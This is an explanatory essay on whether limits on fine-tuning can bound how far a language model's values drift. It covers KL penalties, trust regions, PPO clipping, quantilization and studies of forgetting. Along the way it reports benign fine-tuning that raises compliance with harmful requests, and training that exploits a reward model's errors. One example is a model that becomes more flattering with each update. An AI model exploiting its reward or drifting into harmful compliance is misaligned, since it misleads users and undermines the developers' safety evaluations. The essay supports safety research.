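# Whether limits on update size or training data can bound how far a model's values move

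## What is limited, and what the limit is meant to protect

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model, usually on far less data than its original training used. Developers fine-tune language models to give them a format, a tone, a specialism or a habit of reasoning, and they can keep the change small in several ways. AI safety researchers ask whether any of these methods also limits how far the model's values move. The answer determines how far developers can still rely on a safety test that the model passed before fine-tuning.

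Suppose a company has found that its chat model complies with 2 in 100 harmful requests, and now wants to change the model slightly by fine-tuning it on a few thousand harmless customer-service dialogues. Experiments give little reason to expect the 2% figure to stay nearly the same. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, summarises studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, raised compliance with harmful requests. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports a similar effect in guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. After training on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions, the success rate of attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rise was 13.0 percentage points on the AdvBench benchmark but only 3.2 on HarmBench, so a developer who reran only HarmBench would have missed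 most of the increase. A change in behaviour on inputs that the developer did not mean to affect is called spillover. An extreme form of it is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data leads to broad bad behaviour.

Regulators also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The threshold does not apply to the original developer's own fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The rule allocates legal duties, and the Commission does not offer it as a bound on behaviour. Compute is only one measure of how large a change is, and the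 limits that developers use in training rely on others.

### The distance between two models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of every possible output for a given input. Fine-tuning changes this probability distribution, and the distributions before and after can be compared.

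The reference model is the model as it was before a given stage of training, and developers measure change from it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the training after pretraining into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning towards answers that people like better, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He notes that the reference is most often the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, though it can be a later checkpoint. If the company in the example ran its safety test on one version but measures change from another, even a perfect limit would keep the model close to a version that the company didn't test.

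The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the expected log ratio between the probabilities that two models give to outputs, with the outputs drawn from the first model. For models P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Zero means that the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that, for some harmful request, the reference model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, and that after fine-tuning it does each with probability 0.5. With the new model first, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01), or −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats. With the reference model first, it is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5), or 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats. The first figure is about two and a half times the second for the same change, so a statement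 that a model "stayed within one nat" is ambiguous unless it includes the direction.

The gap widens at the extremes. If the new model always complies, the divergence with the new model first is −ln 0.01, about 4.6 nats. With the reference first it is infinite, because the new model gives no probability to the refusals that the reference usually produces. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the general form of the finite figure. When there are two outcomes, making an event of reference probability q certain gives a divergence of −ln q. For a one-in-a-million event that is 13.8 nats, which is large but finite. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, the divergence with the new model first rules out an output completely only if the reference gives it probability zero. Language models give almost every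 string some probability, so this exclusion seldom applies.

### Four limits

A KL penalty acts on a model's outputs. During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts a multiple of KL(new‖reference) from the reward, so the reward for a response is reduced more the further its probability has risen above its level in the reference model. This is weaker than a cap. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) starts from a cap, which allows only models whose divergence from the reference is at most δ, and describes the penalty as that constraint turned into part of the objective. The conversion removes the cap, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a large divergence. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says early work on language models partly restored the cap with a controller that increased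 the multiple whenever divergence exceeded a target. He adds that developers now mostly use a small fixed multiple or no penalty, and that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 to K3, recent large models from Chinese companies, contain no KL penalty to a reference model. A model may therefore have been trained without this limit.

A trust region also limits outputs, but it caps how far a single update may move the model's output distribution. The change is measured from the model that generated the latest batch of samples, and the original model need not enter the calculation. One recent method that Lambert describes states its cap in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. Total variation runs from 0 to 1, and small steps can add up, so a hundred updates of 0.01 each, all in the same direction, can replace one behaviour with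 its opposite. Trust-region theorems bound what an update can do to expected reward, so applying them to a whole run requires accounting for this accumulated change.

A small learning rate (the factor that scales each update) and few training steps limit how far a model's weights move. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that if no update direction is longer than Γ, the weights move at most αΓT after T steps at learning rate α. For their settings, a rate of 0.0005 and 150 steps, this bound is 0.075Γ, and a further term that pulls the weights back towards their starting point lowers it to about 0.053Γ. They assumed that some Γ exists and did not measure it. Developers often combine a small learning rate with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that they train in place of the full model. An adapter restricts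 the directions in which the model can move, but the distance still depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

A small dataset limits the information that training supplies. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) tests a method that selects 15% of a pool of training examples, aiming to disturb the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Across five models from two families, training on the selected data still produced 40.0% to 68.9% as much KL divergence on a held-out reference set as training on the whole pool. Limiting a dataset's size also doesn't limit the number of updates, because a developer can train on the same examples repeatedly. Latif and colleagues describe one run that used a training set of 30 prompts about 80 times each.

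Usually, only the limits on weights and data restrain supervised fine-tuning, the most common way to adapt a model. Lambert shows that its loss is equivalent to a KL divergence from the training data to the model. The reference model does not appear in that expression, so the loss trains the model to match the data without penalizing it for moving away from the reference model.

Limits on outputs also differ in the contexts they cover. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard form as a cap on the KL divergence averaged over a distribution of prompts. A worst-case limit would instead hold in every context separately, but no developer can check every context. The difference matters most in rare contexts, which have little or no weight in the distribution the developer uses to measure the limit.

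### Weights, behaviour and values

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights, behaviour and values, and limiting the change in one does not necessarily limit the change in the others. The weights are numbers, so anyone with both versions of a model can compute the exact distance between them. Behaviour is what the model outputs in given contexts. Values are the dispositions that determine what the model aims for and refuses across contexts, including contexts it rarely encounters.

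A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on the same harmful requests with visible step-by-step reasoning switched off and on, keeping each model's weights fixed. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the next, and by 2.5 and 1.7 points in the two larger ones. A safety score therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a small change in weights does not establish that the score will hold in an untested one. These results do not show that fine-tuning is dangerous.

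The weights can also move a long way with little measured divergence. For small changes, the KL divergence on the training prompts is roughly ½uᵀFu, where u is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the outputs on those prompts are to movement in each direction. Movement in directions where that sensitivity is close to zero therefore adds almost nothing to the divergence. The same movement could still have a large effect on other prompts, which the formula doesn't cover.

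Values are the hardest of the three to observe, and researchers mostly infer them from behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a model's values as latent and estimate them from the stances it takes. They asked a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", drew five responses to each, and had GPT-4o classify every response as supporting, neutral or opposed. The average on a topic is the model's measured value, and the difference between two checkpoints is the drift. The method detected a real difference on immigration, where fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on logs of user conversations raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, while fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised it by 0.01.

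The values such a method measures depend partly on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the choices they made in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions forced a choice between two values, the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. Allowing the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in those questions raised it to about 0.7, but allowing them in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models. A developer who found a shift of that size after fine-tuning would have to rule out a change in the questionnaire before attributing it to the training. There are also no known correct answers to check the measurements against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes borrowing the checks that economists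 apply to survey answers whose true value nobody knows, such as whether stated demand falls as the price rises. Two older models failed even that check at one income level. The two newest passed every test of consistency with economic theory that the researchers could score, but their results diverged when the researchers compared different ways of measuring the same thing.

Rare failures are also hard to measure by sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write a secure comparison of secret tokens, and 2,000 samples typically contained no failure. Zero failures in 2,000 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 1 in 670. Establishing whether fine-tuning had made the failure rarer took a few hundred thousand samples in total, and the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Those samples were for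 one known failure on one prompt. A disposition that appears only in situations nobody has thought to test may not show up in the sample at all.

A second source of evidence is a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output. Some researchers have linked refusal to a single direction in these activations. Latif and colleagues suggest that anchoring the weights may preserve this direction. They describe an experiment that could refute the idea but did not run it. Even if the direction were preserved, it would determine only part of what a model aims at.

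### A guarantee and a correlation

Much of the evidence that limits work consists of correlations. A good example is *RL's Razor*, a study by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert summarises. It found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its earlier skill the model loses, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). This correlation can help a developer choose between two training runs, but it covers only the runs the researchers carried out, and it concerns lost skills, which are easier to score than values. It also puts the original model first in the divergence, whereas the usual penalty puts the new model first. A guarantee would hold for every model that meets the limit, including models nobody has trained yet and models trained on data chosen to do harm.

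A guarantee must state what quantity it bounds and in which contexts the bound holds, and the size of its constants must be known. One result from Latif and colleagues meets the first two conditions but not the third. It bounds the change in a model's unsafe rate by the distance its weights have moved, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which is the most an output can change per unit change in the weights. They did not estimate this constant, and they warn that it can be large, so the bound could permit the unsafe rate to go from 0% to 100%.

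Their other bound has no unknown constant. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL divergence of at most κ nats keeps the change in the unsafe rate within √(κ/2), so 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. But the bound holds only for the contexts in which the divergence is measured. In their comparison run with a KL penalty, they trained the model under a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, then tested it without the prompt. The divergence logged in training was very small, and, as they note, it does not bound the unsafe rate in plain chat. Both results also concern only the rate at which an automated judge labels responses unsafe. Applying them to values would require showing that a model's dispositions cannot change much while that rate stays nearly constant.

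People who work on fine-tuning hold four views of what the limits can achieve. Some hold that a limit on divergence gives a formal guarantee, because it bounds how much the probability of any behaviour can change. Others take the practical view that small updates keep a model close to where it started, whether or not a theorem proves it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) builds on this view by modelling fine-tuning as movement inside a KL neighbourhood of the starting model. Critics of average limits reply that a model can stay within such a limit while its behaviour in rare contexts changes completely. The most sceptical view is that no existing theory connects the size of an update, however it is measured, to the size of a change in values.

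## The view that a divergence limit gives a guarantee

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that a second model, fitted to people's preferences, scores highly. The scoring model makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL term "the trust region of RLHF" because it keeps the model from moving too far from the distribution it learned earlier. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about limiting the KL divergence with the new model as its first argument. They claim that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference model stay very unlikely under such a limit. A short proof establishes this and shows how unlikely the outcomes stay. They also argue that this protection can fail in novel situations if the reference model only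 imitates someone trustworthy.

### From a divergence to a probability

An event here is any property that an output either has or lacks, such as containing instructions for a weapon. Let p be its probability under the reference model in some context, and q its probability after training. Sorting all possible outputs into two groups, those with the property and those without, cannot increase the divergence between the two models. A limit of K nats on KL(new‖reference) therefore implies

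q · ln(q/p) + (1−q) · ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ K.

Solving for q gives the highest probability that the event can reach. Pinsker's inequality, which gave the earlier bound on the unsafe rate, is simpler and looser:

|q − p| ≤ √(K/2).

This bound holds for all events at once, so it also caps the total variation distance between the two models. The table gives both bounds at three limits, for a one-in-a-million event and for the earlier example of a company whose chat model complied with 2% of harmful requests.

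| Limit K (nats) | Largest change in any probability (Pinsker) | One in a million can rise to | 2% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 0.16% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 71 points | 9.5% | 43% |

Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events. With a limit of 0.1 nats, it allows a one-in-a-million event to reach 22%, while the two-outcome bound allows only 1.2%. No tighter bound follows from K alone, because a model can reach the two-outcome bound exactly by multiplying the probability of every output in the event by one factor and the probability of every other output by another. With a limit of 1 nat, the same event can reach 9.5%, which few people would call very unlikely. Starting from a lower probability helps little, since an event that begins at one in a trillion can still reach 4.3% under the 1-nat limit.

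The figures also depend on the direction of the divergence. If the limit applies to KL(reference‖new), the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 9.5% under a limit of 0.1 nats and to 63% under 1 nat. The divergence in this direction depends mainly on how much probability the common outputs have lost, and very little on how much a rare output has gained. Pinsker's inequality alone doesn't show this difference, because total variation is symmetric and the bound is the same in both directions.

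Even so, unlike testing, the bound covers every event, including failures that nobody has thought to look for, and it holds whatever data, reward or algorithm produced the new model. If K is the average divergence over some distribution of prompts, the same inequality bounds the event's average probability over those prompts, though it may not bound the event's probability on a rare prompt.

The guarantee also depends on the length of the output. Developers often record divergence per token, and by the chain rule for KL divergence the expected per-token values add up to the divergence of the whole response. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a total divergence of 1 nat, so a kind of response that originally had a one-in-a-million probability could rise to 9.5%. At 4,000 tokens it could rise to about 34%, and at around 13,800 tokens, where the total reaches 13.8 nats, it could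 become certain. A per-token limit that protects short customer-service replies may therefore give almost no protection when a model reasons at length before it answers.

### The trust-region theorems

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method TRPO, gives the best-known guarantee for trust regions. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The return is the total reward, discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each later step. The advantage of an action is how much more return it brings than the policy's average in that state.

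Before an update, the developer has samples only from the old policy. From these it is possible to estimate the return of a new policy, on the assumption that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. That estimate, written L, goes wrong as the policies separate, because different actions lead to different states. The theorem bounds the error:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − [4εγ/(1−γ)²] · α²,

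where η is the true expected return, ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and α is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. Schulman and colleagues then replace α² with the largest KL divergence in any state, with the old policy first. If each update maximises the right-hand side, the expected return never falls.

The theorem concerns only expected reward, so it does not bound changes in behaviour that the reward does not measure, and it does not protect against a bad reward. If the scoring model gives higher scores to flattering answers, the theorem's guarantee still holds for a model that becomes more flattering with every update, because its expected reward rises each time.

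The constant is also large, at 39,600ε when γ = 0.99. If no action is worth more than one unit above or below average, so that ε = 1, and the divergence is at most 0.01 nats in every state, the bound allows an error of up to 396. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the entire return cannot exceed 100, so the theorem permits any outcome. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty their theory recommends would make the steps very small, so they replaced it with a cap on the KL divergence, which allows larger steps.

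In principle that cap should hold in every state, which requires one constraint per state. They judged this impractical, so their working algorithm caps the average divergence over the states the old policy visits. They call this a "heuristic approximation" and report that it performed about as well as the worst-case version. Their experiments compared rewards on simulated robots and Atari games, but a policy can earn the same reward while acting quite differently in states it seldom reaches.

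Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the theory closer to the practice by proving a bound that uses the average. If an update keeps the average KL divergence, with the new policy first, within δ, the expected return cannot fall by more than

√(2δ) · γε/(1−γ)².

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) bounds how far performance can fall using the average divergence, measured in the same direction as in TRPO, with the old policy first. The bound still depends on a worst case, because ε is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, including states that neither policy visits often. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a fall of 1,400ε.

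This result comes nearest of all the trust-region results to a safety guarantee, because it applies to any cost as well as to reward. A developer could define the cost as the number of harmful actions and cap it. After each update, the cost could exceed the cap by at most the same expression, with the advantages measured in cost instead of reward. Achiam and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose policies had thousands of parameters. For a language model, someone would have to write a cost function that detects harm, and the guarantee would cover only the actions that function counts as harmful.

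Language models also generate text without a discount, so γ = 1 and the original constant is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for responses of at most T tokens. One of its bounds has an error term of 2ξT(T−1)α², where ξ is the largest possible reward and α is the worst-case total variation at any token. The other uses the average instead of the worst case, and its error term is 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variation over all tokens in the response. This second bound is much tighter for long responses.

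*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of length with a response of 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token. If the largest possible reward is 1, the classical bound on the error is 1,677. Assuming that the divergence of the whole response is only 0.01 nats, the paper's own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation is also known. These are large improvements, but an error bound above 1 still rules out no possible error. Reducing the 8.2 to below 1 would require a limit of about 0.0000015 nats at each token.

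Pinsker's inequality gives a much tighter bound if the only question is how far behaviour has moved. In the same example, a divergence of 0.01 nats over the whole response means that no event's probability, and no average of a reward between 0 and 1, can have changed by more than 7.1 percentage points. The trust-region theorems give such weak results here because they are meant to certify something harder, that an update which looks good on old samples really is an improvement. The case for a guarantee is therefore strongest when it rests on the elementary inequalities and a measured divergence.

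### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models, replaces TRPO's constraint with a simpler rule called clipping. For each sampled token, PPO computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. With the usual setting, a token stops contributing to the update when its ratio is above 1.2 and training is pushing it higher, or when its ratio is below 0.8 and training is pushing it lower.

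This ratio is a bad measure of divergence. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, so PPO doesn't clip the change, although 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although only about one percentage point has moved. The total variation in a state is half the average of |ratio − 1| over all tokens, and PPO uses only a single sample from that average.

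Clipping doesn't keep even the ratio within its limits. It removes a token's contribution to the update but doesn't bring the token's ratio back. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can push that ratio further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that this happens whenever the overall update points in the same direction as the clipped token's own would have. In over a million samples from benchmark tasks, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. On almost all tasks, the largest ratios exceeded 4. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, also note that every ratio equals 1 at the start of each round, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large.

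Wang and colleagues also proved that even a perfectly enforced limit on the sampled ratio would not bound the KL divergence. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the algorithm samples only the first. Training could leave the first token at 0.5, raise the second to 0.5 and lower the third to zero. The sampled ratio would then be exactly 1, but KL(old‖new) would be infinite.

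PPO can still keep divergence low in practice. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with well-tuned settings, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence per step stayed within the 0.07 nats they had allowed TRPO. They attribute this mostly to details of the optimisation. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise describes PPO as dependent on extra measures such as early stopping and adaptive learning rates. A developer who wants to claim that a model stayed close should therefore report the measured divergence, because the clipping setting does not establish that claim.

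*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also tried a KL penalty with an adjustable weight. After each update, the weight doubles if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it was less than the target divided by 1.5. In rare cases, an update's divergence was still far from the target. Because the weight changes only after an update, this method steers the divergence towards a target but does not enforce a maximum.

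Recent methods measure the divergence more directly. Qi and colleagues block a token's update when an estimate of the actual divergence is too large, and report more stable training. Li and colleagues discard a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds the limit. They explain that ignoring only that token would not restore the guarantee, because the two models would remain just as far apart. Like TRPO in 2015, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states its theory with a worst-case divergence but limits an average in practice, in this case over the batch, because the worst case is intractable.

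### Adding up updates

A trust region limits each update separately, so the company in the example has to add up the steps to find out how far the final model has moved from the one it tested.

The KL divergence between a model and its original after several updates can exceed the sum of the divergences of the individual updates. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if B is within one mile of A, and C is within one mile of B, then C is within two miles of A. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence has no such property. Suppose an update with a divergence of 0.01 nats raises the probability of an event from one in a million to 0.16%, and a second update of the same size raises it to about 1%. The final model's divergence from the original is then about 0.08 nats, four times the sum of the two steps.

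Total variation does obey the triangle inequality, so it is safe to convert each step's divergence with Pinsker's inequality and add the results. After n updates of at most δ nats each, no probability in the context can have changed by more than n · √(δ/2). At 0.01 nats per update, each step contributes 0.0707, so the total is 0.99 after 14 updates and 1.06 after 15. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative from the fifteenth update onwards. At the 0.07 nats in the humanoid experiment, it is uninformative from the sixth.

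Real updates will often partly cancel, so adding up worst cases may overstate the likely change, but the limit still permits that total. If 15 updates each raise the probability of the same event as much as a trust region of 0.01 nats allows, an event that began at one in a million ends at about 70%. After roughly 23 such updates, it is certain.

The remedy is to measure the final model's divergence from the original directly. If that divergence is 0.1 nats, the bounds in the table hold however many updates came before. Training with a KL penalty to a fixed reference model already computes this quantity, while training with a trust region around the latest version does not. But if a company uses each released model as the reference for the next round, the steps add up again, and the model can drift far from the original over many rounds.

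### Caps on likelihood ratios

KL divergence protects weakly against rare events because it averages the log ratio of each output's new probability to its probability under the reference model, and a rare output can have an enormous ratio without affecting the average much. A stricter rule would cap the ratio itself, so that no output in a given context could become more than M times as likely as it was under the reference model. The same limit would then hold for any event in that context.

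Quantilization achieves this by design. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising a goal, in work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in the post *New paper* (2015). A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions of some trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%. Any action is therefore at most ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a one-in-a-million action has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of being picked. The expected harm is also at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the harm consists of. A 0.01-quantilizer optimises harder, but the factor rises to 100.

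A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its trusted distribution. A KL limit of 2.3 nats would let a one-in-a-million event rise to about 20%, which is 20,000 times as much as the quantilizer allows. A limit on divergence does not cap the probability ratios, although a cap of M on the ratios keeps the divergence at or below ln M.

Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way. *when to use quantilization* describes the setting for this result as one where the part of the true goal missing from the stated goal can only be a loss, but the loss can be any size. The bound is reassuring only if the trusted distribution causes little harm on average, because ten times a large expected harm is still large.

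These caps also restrict useful training, because a model learns by making some outputs much more likely. Suppose the company wants every reply to follow a house format that the reference model produces once in 10,000 replies. Under a tenfold cap, the format can appear in at most 1 reply in 1,000. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, it can appear in about 15%. Producing it every time requires a limit of about 9.2 nats, which would also let a one-in-a-million event reach about 71%. Divergence measures changes of format and changes of values in the same units, so a limit tight enough to firmly exclude a change of values also prevents much of the change in format.

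The problem is worse for sequences, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the response has 1,000 tokens and the cap for the whole is ten, each token can rise by only about 0.23% on average. If every token may rise by 20%, the cap for the response is about 10 to the power 79, which is no limit in practice. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is the same multiplication, since six successive choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely. A developer can avoid the multiplication by applying the rule once to whole responses, which means generating many complete answers from the reference model, ranking them and returning one from the top tenth. This takes at least ten times the computation, and the answers can never be better than the best tenth that the reference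 already produces.

Researchers who want models to learn faster are loosening the ratio limits instead. Qi and colleagues describe several methods that loosen clipping for unlikely tokens, because tokens that matter for reasoning often start out with low probabilities. *BandPO* (2026) converts a cap on divergence into a separate ratio limit for each token, based on the token's probability. Under the two-outcome bound, a cap of 0.1 nats lets a token at 2% become about 5 times as likely, and a token at one in a million about 12,000 times as likely. Giving the rarest outputs the most room to grow is useful for learning good lines of reasoning, but it is dangerous when the rare output is a harmful act that the reference model almost never commits.

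### What the guarantee covers

A measured divergence limit guarantees that output probabilities stay within a certain range, but it doesn't directly limit changes in the dispositions that produce those outputs. If the reference model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the company's model stays within 0.1 nats of it on those requests, the company's model cannot comply with more than 10.9% of them. This bound holds without any theory of how the model works.

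The company must measure the divergence on the harmful requests, and even then an average can hide a complete change in the model's response to a very rare one. Cohen and colleagues define their limit more strictly, as the largest divergence over everything the model might observe. That would cover rare contexts too, but nobody could check it in full.

The guarantee also depends on how well the developer knows the reference model. If the company's only evidence is 2,000 clean samples, the reference's true failure rate may be as high as 0.15%, and a limit of 0.1 nats would allow the new model's rate to reach about 4.2%. A model can also stay close to the reference while diverging greatly from the person the reference was meant to imitate. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a trusted person who never takes some action and a reference model that very rarely takes it. The person's divergence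 from the reference is tiny, and a new model identical to the reference has zero divergence from it. But the new model's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

This kind of limit also preserves the reference model's faults. If the reference complies with half of all harmful requests, a limit of 0.1 nats on those requests keeps the compliance rate from falling below 28%, however much the developer trains the model to refuse.

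## The view that small updates keep a model close in practice

A guarantee has to cover the worst model that satisfies a limit. People who hold the practical view reply that ordinary training does not select for that model. A developer who rewards correct answers to maths problems, for example, is not rewarding compliance with harmful requests. Supporters of this view therefore give more weight to measurements of how far real training moves a model than to the worst case a theorem allows.

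Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, put this argument into a formula. They consider reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and awards 1 or 0, with a KL penalty of weight β. Suppose the possible responses to a prompt fall into several kinds, and let g be a kind's success rate and s the probability that it is safe. The model that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the reference probability of each kind by w = exp(g/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The safety rate on that prompt therefore changes by

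Cov(s, w) / E[w],

with the covariance and the average computed under the reference model. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero, and the safety rate stays the same however much the success rate improves. If they are linked, the change can be large. At β = 0.05, a response that always succeeds gains a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, over one that always fails.

The derivation also treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on maths can change how it responds to a request for weapon instructions, and the formula leaves this out. The measurements are still encouraging. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, the share of harmful answers to five sets of unsafe prompts was 3.2 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning than before it, and 24.75 points higher after supervised fine-tuning. The supervised results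 came from two public models trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

### Forgetting and divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the most precise evidence for the practical view in *RL's Razor*, the source of the R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many versions with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following, coding and truthfulness, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

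Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but only with substantial losses in the old scores. The losses were worst in maths, where even small gains came with a sharp fall in those scores. Supervised runs on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not remove it.

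Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs to find out what predicts these losses than was practical with language models, so they used a small three-layer network instead. They first trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing. In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. They collected about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints per method. When they plotted forgetting against KL(original‖new) on the digit task, the results from all the methods fell on a single curve. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well.

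| Measure of change | R² of a quadratic fit to forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71, well below 0.96. This lower figure is more relevant to a developer. It leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error in predicting a run's forgetting is still about 54% of the error from guessing the average every time. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

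The low figures for how well weight changes predict forgetting also matter, because a small learning rate and few training steps limit only the weights. In these experiments, large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes did. The best predictor is also the divergence that takes the original model as its first argument, and this direction gives weaker protection against rare outputs becoming common.

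A third factor could explain the correlation between divergence and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also ran experiments that changed the training labels. In one, they calculated for each digit image the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's output, which preserves the relative probabilities the network gave those labels. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest that the distribution the model learns, rather than the training algorithm, causes forgetting. But both come from the digit network, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism and do not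 know how the relation behaves in the largest models.

### Why a model's own outputs keep it close

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards answers that someone else wrote, no matter how much they differ from what the model would write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that succeed.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, 15% by algebra and 5% by trial and error. Discarding the wrong answers gives a model that always succeeds and uses algebra three times out of four. Its divergence from the original, with the new model first, is −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other model that always succeeds can be closer in this direction. Training on a textbook that only uses trial and error would also give a model that always succeeds, but its divergence would be −ln 0.05, or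 3.0 nats. If the textbook's solution were one that the original model would write once in a million attempts, the trained model would still always succeed, but its divergence would be 13.8 nats.

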